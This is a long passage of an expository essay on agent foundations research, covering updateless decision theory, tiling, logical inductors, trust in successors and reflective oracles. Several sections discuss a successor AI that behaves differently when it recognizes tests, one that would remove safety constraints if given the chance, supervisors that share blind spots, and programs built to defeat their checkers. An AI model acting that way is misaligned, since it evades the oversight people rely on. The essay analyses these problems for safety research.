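Some philosophers see no conflict here. They argue that the right thing to do and the right sort of agent to be are different questions, so refusing can be the right action even though it is better to be an agent that pays. In his 2026 essay *Coherent Care*, Demski replies that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, so good advice shouldn't set those decisions against each other. He would test a decision rule by running it through the whole problem, including Omega's prediction, and looking at the average result, which is $45 higher for paying than for refusing.

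For the test to be fair, the rule has to receive accurate information about its situation, and Demski considers two definitions of "accurate". Under the first, an observation must come with the right probabilities for the agent that makes it, but if the coin lands tails, Omega may still ask what the agent would have done on seeing heads. This definition favours UDT.

In the second version, Omega can't fool the agents it imagines, so they must know that they may be imaginary. An agent that seems to see heads can't be sure the coin landed heads, because it may exist only in Omega's prediction. If it considers both equally likely and cares about the money either way, paying is again worth $45, and the agent can work this out without UDT. Demski thinks the first definition is more general, but he could imagine changing his mind.

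Demski also allows for an agent that refuses to pay because it wants money only in the real world, not in a world that might have been. We could treat the agent's heads self and tails self as having different interests, and object to a policy only if another would be better for one of them and no worse for the other. Paying is worse than refusing for the heads self, so refusing is acceptable. Demski says he hasn't fully worked out this idea.

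The essay concedes that UDT has a drawback. CDT and EDT need only the agent's current beliefs, whereas UDT also needs a prior, and it isn't obvious what that should be. For example, it's unclear which mathematical truths the prior should include.

### One calculation for a whole life

UDT agents seem to have no need to bind themselves, and Demski and colleagues set out to prove this. They say that one decision-maker trusts another if it does not prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. Trust is always relative to some set of possible modifications. A design tiles if an agent's earlier selves trust its later selves in this sense.

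In their model, a policy assigns an action to every observation, including the agent's memories. Some actions are self-modifying, which means they change how the agent will respond to other observations. Each of these has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but doesn't modify the agent. For example, a robot can rewire itself with a soldering iron or only pretend to. If we replace every self-modifying action in a policy with its counterpart, and write into the policy the changes those actions would have made, we get a policy with the same outward behavior and no self-modification. They call this the effective policy.

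A later version of Dai's theory, UDT 1.1, chooses everything at once:

> Choose the policy π that maximizes E(u | my policy is π).

Here u is the agent's utility and E is the expected value according to its prior. Suppose the world is fair, meaning that policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. In a fair world, an agent may lose utility for walking east, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python. Every self-modifying policy is then exactly as good as its effective policy, which involves no self-modification. So a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Any theorem of this kind needs some fairness assumption, because otherwise agents could lose utility just for not modifying themselves.

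The proof is short because it leaves out the difficult part, which is trusting a decision the agent hasn't made yet. The agent never has to do this because a single calculation settles everything it will ever do. Like the usual model of a rational agent, UDT 1.1 requires the agent to plan every response in advance, which no realistic agent could do.

Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, is more promising because it chooses one response at a time:

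> On observing o, choose the action a that maximizes E(u | I respond to o with a).

The expectation still comes from the prior, but the agent can now be uncertain about how it will respond to other observations, which can make it coordinate badly with itself. Suppose the agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which, and is told to press one a second time. It wins $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it is 90% confident that its other choice is red, then pressing red is worth $4.50 and pressing green only $1. An agent that reasons this way both times gets $5, and would have preferred to rewire itself to press green.

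Demski and colleagues first assume that such traps don't occur. They suppose that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its actions also looks at least as good to the agent. Tiling follows almost immediately. But they admit that the agent then trusts itself only because they have assumed, without justification, that it thinks its own decisions are good.

### Trusting a choice one hasn't made

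Their main theorem gives the agent more to reason about. Suppose the agent at the reservoir expects that a storm may come tomorrow. Today it can rewire itself so that in a storm it will open the gates halfway, or it can do something ordinary and decide about the gates when the storm comes. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- **Limited self-modification.** A self-modifying action changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and the new response isn't itself a self-modification.
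- **Fine-grained fairness.** Rewiring is exactly as good as pretending to rewire, given that the agent would open the gates halfway in a storm anyway.
- **Faith in joint argmax.** ("Argmax" means the option that maximizes something.) Consider the best pair of actions, one for today and one for the storm. The agent expects to do at least as well if its response to the storm is "whichever action belongs to the best pair" as it would if that action were named.
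- **Action coordination.** The agent is certain that the storm action that looks best by itself is also the one in the best pair.
- **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 in the storm, though it needn't know which action this will lead to.

The proof starts with the value of rewiring and shows that the best ordinary action is worth at least as much:

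1. By fine-grained fairness, rewiring is worth the same as pretending to rewire today and opening the gates halfway in the storm.
2. Pretending is an ordinary action. So this is worth no more than the best ordinary action for today combined with opening the gates halfway.
3. That combination is worth no more than the best pair of actions.
4. By faith in joint argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best ordinary action today, given that the agent's response to the storm will be "whichever action belongs to the best pair".
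5. By action coordination, we can replace this description with "whichever action looks best by itself".
6. The agent already knows that it will take the action that looks best by itself, so this condition adds nothing. What remains is the value of the best ordinary action today.

Rewiring is therefore never strictly better than not rewiring. But it can be equally good, so the theorem doesn't rule out an indifferent agent rewiring itself. The theorem also doesn't cover the agent with the two buttons, which violates action coordination because red looks best by itself but green belongs to the best pair.

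The limits on self-modification are severe. *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026) reports that a second paper by Demski, *Communication & Trust*, no longer treats self-modifying actions as a separate class whose effects are certain. In that paper, every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's later reasoning.

### How good will my next move be?

The agent in this theorem trusts a decision without knowing what it will be, but step 4 still requires it to know a lot. Demski and colleagues compare faith in joint argmax to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move you will make.

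Imagine a position in which a queen sacrifice wins 99% of the time and every other move wins 60% of the time. If someone suggests the sacrifice, the player can work out that it is worth 99%. But before studying the position, the player knows only that they will play whichever move turns out to look best, and they might put their chances at 70%. The assumption requires them to say at least 99%. (They may overestimate, since the assumption sets only a lower limit.)

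An agent that violates the assumption in this way may want to bind itself. It values rewiring itself to play the sacrifice at 99%, and leaving the choice until later at only 70%. But it would have found the sacrifice later anyway, so it distrusts its future choice only because it hasn't done the calculation yet.

A logically omniscient agent would not have this problem. It would already know which move its own comparison picks, so it would assign the same value to "whichever move is best" and "the queen sacrifice" when they describe the same move. An agent with limited time may not know that the two descriptions match. Action coordination requires similar knowledge, because the agent must be certain that two different maximizations will pick the same action.

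These assumptions also place one expectation inside another, since the agent estimates the value of acting on its own future estimates. Demski and colleagues suggest handling this with the self-referential credence function of Christiano and his co-authors, but no agent could compute that function, so the result would still be unrealistic.

### When evidence should count

The obvious next step is to use a logical inductor, which has limited time and can learn about its own beliefs. The first obstacle is that UDT relies on the prior, and an inductor's early prices can be almost anything. An agent that always acted on its first beliefs would be bound by opinions it formed before it had time to think.

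Demski and colleagues use a variant of counterfactual mugging to show that a UDT agent doesn't have to ignore everything it learns. Omega uses a biased coin, and every bias is equally likely. Omega lets the agent watch some demonstration flips before the official flip. The result depends on what Omega considers when the official flip lands tails.

In one version, Omega considers only what the agent would have done after the demonstrations it actually saw. Let h be the agent's estimate of the probability of heads. Paying is worth $100 × (1 − h) − $10 × h, so the agent should pay when h is below 10/11, or about 91%, and refuse when it is above.

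For example, suppose there are ten demonstration flips. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, k heads in n flips give an estimate of h = (k + 1)/(n + 2). After nine heads and one tail, h is 10/12, so paying gains about $8.33 on average and the agent pays. After ten heads, h is 11/12, so paying would lose about 83 cents on average and the agent refuses. The agent still learns from the demonstrations, because that is the policy it chooses using its prior.

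In the other version, if the official flip lands tails, Omega pays $100 with a probability equal to the chance that the agent would have paid on heads, averaged over everything the demonstrations might have shown. Here the agent should pay even after ten heads. Before any flips, there is a 1/12 chance that all ten demonstrations and the official flip will land heads, so a plan to refuse after ten heads saves an average of 83 cents. But ten heads come up in one-sixth of the cases where Omega asks for money, so the plan also lowers the chance of getting the $100 by one-sixth whenever the official flip lands tails, which costs an average of $8.33.

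A UDT agent thus takes account of the demonstrations exactly when Omega does. Demski and colleagues express the general point by dividing an expected value among the possible observations:

> E(u | φ) = Σₒ p(o | φ) · E(u | φ, o)

Let φ be the claim that the agent responds to a particular observation in a certain way. If φ has almost no effect on the probability of each observation or on the outcomes after the other observations, then only that observation's term in the sum matters to the choice, so the agent acts as it would if it had updated on that observation.

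They would like an agent to treat its own calculations in the same way, acting as if it had updated on them unless it has a good reason not to. A bad prior would then do less damage, because later thinking could correct it. They don't yet know how to make an agent do this.

### A mugging with a digit of π

A simpler policy would be to update on every calculation and be updateless only about observations. Thinking would then never leave the agent worse informed when it acts. But Omega can replace the coin with a distant digit of π. If the digit is odd, Omega asks for $10, and if it is even, Omega rewards agents that would have paid had it been odd. An agent that follows this policy and has computed that the digit is odd will refuse to pay. Before computing the digit, it would have liked to commit to paying, and it would have built another agent to pay on its behalf if it could, so the policy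 doesn't tile in such cases. An agent that pays despite knowing the digit is odd is called logically updateless.

Soon after the paper on logical induction appeared, the essay *Universal Inductors* named a logically updateless version of UDT as the next goal. A universal inductor learns about a particular theory by conditioning, rather than by receiving a stream of theorems. *A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors* describes an agent built this way. The agent could be updateless about which logical theory was true, but the mugging with π requires being updateless about the results of computations, which turned out to be different. *Doubts about Updatelessness* questions whether full updatelessness is achievable, based on similar thoughts about universal inductors.

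Demski suggested a substitute in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. A logical inductor that has run only briefly chooses a policy for using the beliefs of one that has run much longer. If the first inductor hasn't learned the digit yet, it can choose to pay. This handles several of the problems that seem to need logical updatelessness, but Demski didn't expect it to give the insight that a real solution would. Someone also has to decide how long to run the first inductor, because its beliefs are arbitrary if it stops too early and it will have already learned the digit if it runs too long.

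A separate difficulty for agents based on logical inductors is reasoning sanely about actions they won't take. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* lists this as the other main obstacle, and then discusses what one could do about updatelessness if someone solved this problem first.

In 2023, Martín Soto and Demski specified extra conditions on a logical inductor that make it possible to define a version of updateless decision theory. According to Demski and colleagues, this version wasn't very good and didn't lead to a tiling theorem. By February 2024, Soto was arguing that updatelessness doesn't solve most problems.

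### Turning a change of mind into an observation

A UDT agent chooses responses to observations, so a logically updateless agent needs to know what counts as an observation. With a coin flip, the observation is how the coin lands. But an agent that thinks for longer changes its beliefs without seeing anything new. A list of the sentences it has proved doesn't fully describe what it knows, because it also draws rough inferences from them. Demski and colleagues therefore treat the agent's entire list of credences as the observation.

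On any day, a logical inductor has meaningful prices for only finitely many sentences. A sentence that states all those prices is far longer than any of the sentences priced, so the inductor has no meaningful price for it. UDT has to weigh possible observations by their probabilities, but the inductor has no meaningful probabilities for its own belief states.

Sam Eisenstat, in unpublished work that Demski and colleagues describe, addresses this with Bayesian logical induction. He calls a sentence small on a given day if the market gives it a real price that day, and large otherwise. We can change the prices of large sentences however we like without making the inductor exploitable. Let Qₙ be the original inductor's price list on day n. Eisenstat defines new credences Pₙ by these rules:

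- For small sentences, Pₙ is the same as Qₙ, apart from some rounding that keeps the number of possible price lists finite.
- Given that the price list on a later day will be Q, Pₙ gives every sentence the price it has in Q. Given the lists for several later days, Pₙ uses the last one.
- The credence in a sentence today is the average of its possible prices tomorrow, weighted by today's credence in each possible list.

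The agent can treat a change of mind that came from thinking as an ordinary Bayesian update. Suppose the price of a sentence is 50 cents today and 70 cents on tomorrow's list. Tomorrow the agent can condition on the new list, just as it would on seeing a coin land heads, and its credence rises to 70%.

The second rule is a strong form of van Fraassen's reflection principle, so it has the same problem with a sentence about its own future price. Eisenstat requires the credences to respect only propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not"), which is too weak to show that a price list makes such a sentence true or false, so the problem is not a formal contradiction. But it suggests that the rules leave out something important.

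Demski and colleagues point out a simpler gap in the rules, which is that an agent can satisfy them all by being certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. It would then have given probability zero to any change that actually happens. Its prices for small sentences probably don't predict that nothing will change, so its small and large beliefs don't fit together.

Demski and colleagues suggest two further conditions. The first is that the agent's estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates. The second, from Soto, is that an agent that believes a general claim should also believe each instance of it, even if the instance is a long sentence. This could help the agent apply what it has learned about the consequences of its actions to sentences too long for the market to price. They conjecture that some version of these conditions would make UDT 1.0 work for a learner,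 but they haven't proved it.

### Letting the errors shrink

An unreviewed note from 2026, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, instead allows the agent to underestimate the value of its later choice by some amount ε. The proof of the main theorem uses faith in joint argmax only once, and the other steps don't magnify the error, so rewiring can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε. For example, if the chess player's estimate is 29 percentage points too low, binding themselves to a move can look at most 29 points better than choosing later.

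To make the error shrink, the note uses *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), which studies choice without logical omniscience. The paper's agent faces a long series of decisions and estimates how much reward it will get from each. It considers hypotheses that recommend actions and promise rewards for taking them. If tests show that following a hypothesis reliably yields the promised rewards, the agent's own estimates must eventually be at least as high as those promises. In the long run, the agent's estimates can't exceed its actual rewards on average, so its average reward must be at least as high as the best promise that reliably holds up.

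If one hypothesis recommends the best pair of actions, the average difference in value between that pair and what the agent does goes to zero. The note adds conditions under which the errors from the other assumptions also go to zero on average. The agent's preference for modifying itself therefore disappears on average.

A guarantee that holds only on average is weak for an agent that could permanently modify itself, because one decision may be enough to do so. The errors could remain large on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, since these days become too rare to affect the average. On any of them, the agent might still prefer to modify itself.

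The main version of the result also assumes that the agent's action in one situation is no evidence about its action in the other. Suppose action A today is worth 0.9 if the agent responds well to a storm and 0.2 if it responds badly, while action B is worth 0.8 or 0.1. A is better whichever way the agent responds. But if the agent expects to respond badly if it takes A and well if it takes B, it will value A at 0.2 and B at 0.8, and choose B. The assumption rules this out, but it seems strong when the same decision rule makes both choices.

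The note offers two ways to do without it. One limits the result to situations in which the agent's actual choice today is best whatever it chooses later. The agent can check this condition for itself, but may still miss the best policy overall. The other has the agent commit to trying every pair of actions infinitely often, though less and less frequently. Fine-grained fairness lets the agent learn what rewiring itself would be worth without doing it. The agent can pretend to rewire, open the gates halfway in the next storm and see what happens.

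This method needs an endless supply of similar situations, so an agent that has to decide only once can't use it. To justify trust in the reservoir agent, the method would also require the agent to keep trying the option of shutting every gate in a storm, forever, which would flood the valley repeatedly.

Even with exploration, the note covers only changes to a single response. Demski and colleagues expect some such limit to remain for any learner, because an agent can't observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself in a finite time. The argument also depends on the agent and its later self using the same prices. A successor that learns with its own inductor has different prices, and the note leaves that case open. According to his profile at MATS, a research mentoring programme, Demski is now studying when one inductor should trust another.

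## Can trust in a successor be learned from its track record?

The obvious evidence for whether one learner should trust another is how often the other has been right. In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Christiano argues that an agent should treat its own judgments much as it treats the views of wise peers. A peer's opinion is evidence, and it counts for more if the peer has usually been right, but other evidence can outweigh it. Christiano thinks people trust themselves in this way too, based on experience of how their beliefs have turned out rather than on an axiom that those beliefs are true.

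The same idea applies to a successor. Suppose the agent at the reservoir has watched its successor assess many gate settings. The successor approved 95% of the settings that turned out safe and 1% of those that turned out unsafe. It now approves a setting that the agent would otherwise have given a 50% chance of being safe. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the setting is safe rises to 0.95 × 0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5), or about 99%.

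But suppose the successor approves shutting every gate in a storm, which the agent had given a one-in-a-million chance of being safe. By the same calculation, the approval raises that chance to only about one in 10,000, so the agent still won't shut the gates. It never needs the general principle that whatever its successor approves is safe, so it doesn't matter that Löb's theorem stops it from proving that principle.

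Christiano's view also handles sentences about one's own credences. Let X be the sentence "at noon, my credence in X is below 50%". At noon the agent's credence in X is 49%, and a minute later it learns this. Christiano says it should change its mind and believe X, because a credence of 49% makes X true. He compares this to learning "I gave Y a credence of 49%, and Y is true". Once the agent knows the answer, its earlier opinion is no longer relevant. (The sentence has to specify a time. If X were about whatever credence the agent has at the moment, believing X would make it false.)

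Christiano admits that it's still unclear how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy, and what exactly it knows once it has learned this.

### Good forecasts and good decisions

A successor with an excellent forecasting record may still make bad decisions, because it may have different goals. Work on Total Trust connects deferring to an expert's beliefs with letting the expert choose. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) builds on this work and shows that the connection no longer holds when the expert's values differ from one's own. One then has to weigh the expert's better knowledge against its different aims.

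Suppose the agent picks the best gate setting in 90% of storms. Its successor can identify the best setting in 99% of storms, but in 5% of storms it deliberately picks a worse one that generates more electricity. The successor therefore picks the best setting in about 94% of storms (0.95 × 0.99), so the agent may do better by handing over control, even though their aims differ.

This comparison assumes the successor's mistakes are no worse than the agent's. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* adds a third factor, reach, because a new decision-maker may have options the old one lacked. If the successor can also open a tunnel under the dam, it could save the valley in a storm the agent could not have handled, or cause a flood the agent could not have caused. A record from before it had the tunnel provides little evidence about either outcome.

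### What 300 successes show

Suppose the successor handles 300 simulated storms without an overflow. If it failed in 1% of storms, the probability of such a run would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%.

Suppose ten versions run in a row, each built by the one before, and each controls the gates for one storm. If each version has a 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one overflow is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. To keep the total below 1%, each version's failure rate would have to be about 0.1%. To show this with the same confidence, each version would have to get through about 3,000 storms without a failure.

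The 1% bound assumes that the simulated storms are independent samples of the storms the successor will face, that the successor behaves the same way in tests as in use, and that someone notices every failure. The 9.6% figure assumes that each version still has a 1% chance of failing when all the earlier ones have succeeded. If the versions tend to fail together, the chance that at least one fails is lower, falling to 1% if either all ten fail or none does. It can't exceed 10%, however the failures are related.

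Christiano thinks related changes tend to fail together. He also expects an AI system to need tens of major changes to itself, not billions. Ten improvements of 30% each would make it about 13.8 times as efficient (1.3¹⁰), and by then its better design abilities would have made the original work obsolete. He estimates that saving up small changes until they amount to a 30% improvement would slow progress by less than a quarter.

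To catch the failures that remain, Christiano relies partly on several supervisory systems, including earlier versions that watch their successors. He expects the failures of related changes to be correlated, but he thinks an unexpected situation is unlikely to cause bugs in several supervisors at once. Both could be true if engineers build the supervisors in different ways. But if the supervisors are mostly older versions of the same system, they could easily share its blind spots.

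### Questions without answers

A track record covers only questions that somebody has settled. Suppose one hypothesis is that the successor judges all storms well, and another is that it judges well only storms small enough for the agent to check. Both predict a perfect record on the small storms, so that record can't change their relative odds. If the agent starts out thinking them equally likely, it will still think so however many successes it sees.

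The agent needs some other reason to favour one hypothesis over the other, such as a preference for simple hypotheses or knowledge of how the successor works. People know a lot about how other people work. We expect a good doctor to be right about a treatment we can't evaluate, partly because we know how doctors train and what sort of mistakes people make. Deference also depends on the topic. In an example from *local trust*, we don't expect the same doctor to be right about our careers.

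For the same reason, Christiano doubted that a model trained on easy sentences would judge hard ones well, though on Arbital he allows that a simple skill such as multiplication might carry over. Researchers could also train a model on people's best guesses about the hard sentences, but the model would then learn to predict those guesses, which may be wrong.

Christiano's doubt about hard sentences also seems to apply to his advice about wise peers. An agent can learn from experience how much weight to give a peer's opinions on questions like those it has already seen answered, but a smarter successor is most useful to it on other kinds of questions.

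The successor's choices also affect which of its judgments get tested. If it keeps the gates open throughout a storm, nobody finds out whether closing them would have been safe. A successor that always avoids the options it misjudges could have a perfect record and still be wrong about those options.

A learner may also trust too little. Spiegler (2025), in *Machine-Learning to Trust*, studies an endless line of agents who remember only one period and decide whether to trust the next agent. Trusting requires a sacrifice that varies with the circumstances. Each agent predicts what the others will do using a simplified model that sorts situations into groups, with one prediction for each group. More groups make the predictions more accurate, but each group adds a penalty, as in many machine-learning methods that discourage needless complexity. Spiegler finds that these agents can sustain trust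 in significantly fewer cases than agents in the standard equilibrium, whose beliefs about each other are correct.

### Mistakes that can't be undone

An agent can learn from a mistake only if it gets another chance. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and reward, a trap is a situation the agent can never leave and in which it always does badly. Suppose the agent at the reservoir must pull one of two levers. In one possible world, the left lever destroys the dam, and in another, the right lever does. If the agent sees nothing beforehand that tells the two worlds apart, no learning method can do well in both. Researchers who prove that a learner will do well therefore usually assume that there are no traps, or that the agent can start again after each attempt.

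Handing over control permanently could be a trap. The agent would also never finish observing the consequences, a problem Demski and colleagues found with permanent self-modification.

The agent could try out the successor for a month while keeping the power to take back control. It would learn how the successor behaves under supervision, but not what the successor does once nobody can take back control, which the agent needs to know before giving up that power.

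Kosoy responds to traps differently, by giving the learner an adviser, such as a person, who can act in its place. The learner hands over decisions that it thinks might be dangerous and watches what the adviser does. Kosoy proved a regret bound for this kind of learner in problems with finitely many situations, actions and hypotheses. The proof assumes that the adviser avoids traps and has some chance of taking the best action.

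The learner thus avoids traps because it can trust the adviser from the start, without having to learn to. Assuming the adviser is trustworthy is reasonable when an experienced engineer is advising on gate settings. It's harder to defend when the decision is which successor to build, because the engineer may never have seen a similar one.

### Passing for the wrong reasons

The calculation for 300 storms also assumes that the agent chose the successor before testing it. Suppose the agent instead tests 1,000 designs, each on its own set of 300 storms, and every design fails in 2% of storms. Any particular design has only a 0.23% chance of passing without a failure (0.98³⁰⁰), but there is about a 90% chance that at least one of the thousand will pass. If the agent looks only at the record of a design that passed, it will conclude that the failure rate is below 1%, when it is actually 2%.

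The agent can correct this by testing the winner on 300 new storms, and the winner will almost certainly fail. New storms don't help if the successor can recognize a test and behaves differently outside of tests. MATS makes this point more generally in its description of Demski's research, saying that intelligent agents can break patterns that seemed reliable, often on purpose. In *Seeking Collaborators*, an earlier call for people to join that research, Demski says that if an AI system would remove its safety constraints given the chance, we are in effect fighting it and must make sure it never gets the chance. As long as we succeed, its record will look just like that of a system that would have kept the constraints.

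Christiano doubts that ordinary bugs cause this kind of trouble. To go undetected, a bug would have to leave a program behaving almost exactly as intended while subtly changing its goal, and most bugs don't do that. This is a good argument about accidental bugs, but it is less convincing when a system generates many candidates and keeps those that pass its tests, because the selection favours any flaw that the tests can't detect.

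*The Self-Improvement Problem* proves an extreme version of this result. A checker is a program that takes a proposed new version of an agent and always returns "accept" or "reject". Suppose a version is good if it outputs 1 on a certain input and bad otherwise, and the current version is bad. A new version can contain its own code, run the checker on that code, and output 0 if the checker accepts and 1 if the checker rejects. So the checker either accepts a version that is no improvement or rejects one that is. The proof uses the same trick as the program that does the opposite of what its forecaster predicts.

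So no checker can accept every improvement and reject everything else. A checker that makes random choices can't do this reliably either. If it were right at least two-thirds of the time on every proposal, another program could calculate its exact probability of accepting and give the more likely answer, and that program would be a perfect checker. Keeping the checker's code secret makes it harder to write the version that defeats it, but such a version still exists. The theorem doesn't apply to a checker that asks a person.

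This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that a checker will fail on the versions an agent is likely to propose. The paper acknowledges that the part about checkers is close to a theorem by Henry Gordon Rice. A checker can also avoid one kind of error by making more of the other. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which changes its code only after proving that the change helps, never accepts a bad change if its proofs are sound. But the paper shows that, for the kind of score in this example, any such checker must miss infinitely many real improvements. A program can list every provable improvement, but no program can list all the real ones, because some are improvements only over versions that run forever without giving an answer.

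The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, replaces the proofs with tests. It rewrites its own code, tests the new versions on programming tasks, and builds further versions from those it keeps. It can therefore use changes that nobody could prove to be improvements, but its evidence for them is a track record and has the same limits as any other.

### Every test passed, every change for the worse

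A time limit avoids the contradiction. The checker can consider a fixed number of proposed versions, run each for a fixed number of steps, and count only answers that arrive in time. A version that tried to run this checker inside itself would run out of time before it could answer. *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that such a checker can find an improvement whenever the proposals include one, if "improvement" means a better score within the time limit.

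The paper then shows how a series of these improvements can make an agent worse. For example, an agent might solve all ten of its tasks, but too slowly to meet the time limit. Its measured score, which counts only tasks solved within the limit, is 0, and its true score is 10. Each new version solves one more task within the limit but loses the ability to solve another. After one change, the measured score is 1 and the true score is 9. After five changes, both are 5.

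The checker made no mistakes by its own standard, and nobody tried to deceive it. But all five changes made the agent worse, so assigning each change a 1% risk and multiplying would not have helped. Repeating the tests occasionally with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. The paper leaves open how quickly an agent could get worse if whatever proposes the changes adapts to the schedule of these longer tests.

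### One inductor judging another

Demski is currently trying to describe trust between different learners mathematically. According to MATS, the project uses one logical inductor to represent the progress of human science and philosophy and another to represent the progress of AI, to study when one should trust the other. Demski has put updateless decision theory aside for now, so both inductors simply update on what they learn.

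He and Anson Berns have been adapting Total Trust to this setting, with the human inductor (H) as the agent and the AI inductor (A) as the expert.

A track record might produce this kind of trust through trading. Suppose H's market receives A's prices each day. A trader could buy whatever H prices lower than A does and sell whatever H prices higher. If A is usually right and the questions are settled soon afterwards, the trader will keep making money. No fast trader can exploit a logical inductor without limit, so H's prices would have to take account of A's until the trade stopped being profitable. This trade doesn't require A and H to be the same program, unlike the trade that gives an inductor trust in its own later prices.

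However, this argument has the same limits as any argument from a track record. If a question is never settled, the trader may never collect its winnings, so nothing forces H to follow A. H could also trust a bad A for a long time before learning better, which would be too late if H had already handed over control permanently.

In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski expected that researchers could completely solve the problems about logical inductors without learning much about when people should trust AI. He thought the solutions would mainly concern trust between AI systems with fully specified values. People are often unsure of their own values, and they can't check answers to moral questions the way they check a calculation.

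The project has not yet produced a theorem that Demski has fully checked. He has concentrated on positive results and Berns on negative ones, and AI systems have done much of the mathematics and written the proofs in Lean. Demski released the notes and transcripts in 2026 before reading the Lean proofs himself, and warned readers to be cautious. He had already found several large gaps between what the AI systems claimed and what Lean verified. Even a correct proof would not settle whether the model describes people and AI well.

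Demski also says that the model ignores self-fulfilling prophecies. People who trust an AI system's forecasts will act on them, and their actions may determine whether the forecasts come true. Each inductor is then part of the world that the other is trying to predict.

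## Can a learner have a correct model of a world that contains it?

The usual guarantees for a learner assume that the true world is one of the possibilities it considers. This assumption is hard to meet when the world contains other learners trying to predict that learner.

A Bayesian learner starts with credences in a list of possible worlds and conditionalizes on what it sees. It forecasts by averaging the forecasts of all the worlds on its list, weighted by its current credence in each. If it starts with a credence of one in a thousand in the true world, it gives any sequence of events at least a thousandth of the sequence's true probability, because the true world contributes that much to the average. Each time the learner gives what happens only half its true probability, its probability for the whole sequence halves relative to the true one. Ten halvings would take it below a thousandth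 of the true probability, so the learner can make an error of this size at most nine times, unless at other times it gives what happens more than its true probability. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that the forecasts of such a learner approach the true probabilities with probability 1.

The world can keep changing and can contain other learners, but it has to be one of the hypotheses the learner considers. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth, and learning theorists call it realizability.

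A Bayesian learner may never settle on one hypothesis if none of those it considers is true. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only the hypotheses that it lands heads 30% of the time and that it lands heads 70% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 70% by 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same amount. After a hundred flips, it is common to have ten more heads than tails, which makes the odds nearly 5,000 to 1. The learner is then almost certain of a false hypothesis. If it keeps watching, it will later become almost certain of the other one, and it will go back and forth forever.

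### Why a learner's equals are missing from its list

A learner that runs every hypothesis on its list needs more time than any one of them takes, so two equally powerful learners can't be on each other's lists. Adding slower programs to the lists doesn't help, because it makes both learners slower too.

Unlimited computing power doesn't solve the problem either. Marcus Hutter's idealized agent AIXI considers every environment that a program can simulate, but no program can carry out AIXI's reasoning. So if a world contains two such agents, neither considers any environment that contains the other.

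Some small lists do contain a grain of truth. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example using an endlessly repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Say each player earns $2 in a round if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns $3 and the other nothing. Each player believes the other will cooperate until some fixed round (or forever), switch to defecting earlier if its opponent defects, and never switch back. The best reply is to cooperate until the other player seems likely enough to defect soon, then defect forever. This reply is a strategy of the same kind, so each player's list includes what the other will do. The players end up either both cooperating forever or both defecting forever.

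The list stops working if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. A player who has defected may now want to try cooperating again, in case the other player is willing to do the same, but no strategy on the list does this.

We could add the missing strategy, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can leave another strategy missing. Adding the first player's best reply to the second player's list changes the second player's beliefs, and therefore its best reply. That new reply may be missing from the first player's list, and adding it there changes the first player's best reply again. The process ends only if we find lists that already contain the best replies they lead to.

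Such lists would be valuable because of a theorem Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993. If players in an endlessly repeated game have a grain of truth and always do what is best according to their beliefs, they eventually come close to playing a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. But later theorems by John Nachbar and by Dean Foster and Peyton Young suggested that no large list could meet the grain-of-truth condition.

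### Two programs and two pennies

In the game of matching pennies, two players each put down a coin. The first player wins a dollar if the coins match, and the second wins it if they don't. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code and have unlimited computing power but no source of randomness. If the first could predict that the second would play heads, it would play heads. But if the second could predict that, it would play tails. So they can't both predict correctly. If each tries to predict the other by running the other's code, neither ever finishes.

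People solve this problem by tossing their coins. Game theory allows random strategies, but it treats players as special objects separate from the rest of the world. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, wanted a theory in which players are ordinary parts of the world, like rocks or clouds. To build one, they used the oracles that also appear in the procrastination paradox.

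A query to a reflective oracle O consists of a program M and a fraction p. The program can toss coins and query O, and it always outputs 1 or 0. The query means roughly "is the probability that M outputs 1 greater than p?", and O returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. It must meet two conditions:

> If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, then O(M, p) = 1.
>
> If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, then O(M, p) = 0.

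If the probability is exactly p, O may return either answer, or choose between them at random with any probability. It makes a new random choice every time, even when the query is the same.

Now let M be the program that queries O about itself and outputs the opposite of the answer:

> M = 1 − O(M, 1/2)

Let q be the probability that O returns 1 for this query. Then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above 1/2, O would always have to return 1, so M would never output 1. If 1 − q were below 1/2, O would always have to return 0, so M would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so 1 − q must be 1/2. The oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, so M outputs 1 half the time, and both conditions hold.

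Other programs can require a biased coin. If M used 9/10 in its query instead of 1/2, O would have to return 1 with probability 1/10.

M resembles the program that runs a forecaster on itself and then does the opposite. That program defeats every forecaster because it gets the exact forecast as input and can respond differently to 49.99% and 50%. M gets only the result of a coin toss. The oracle is right about M's probabilities, but no one can tell from this what M will do on a particular run.

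### Why reflective oracles exist

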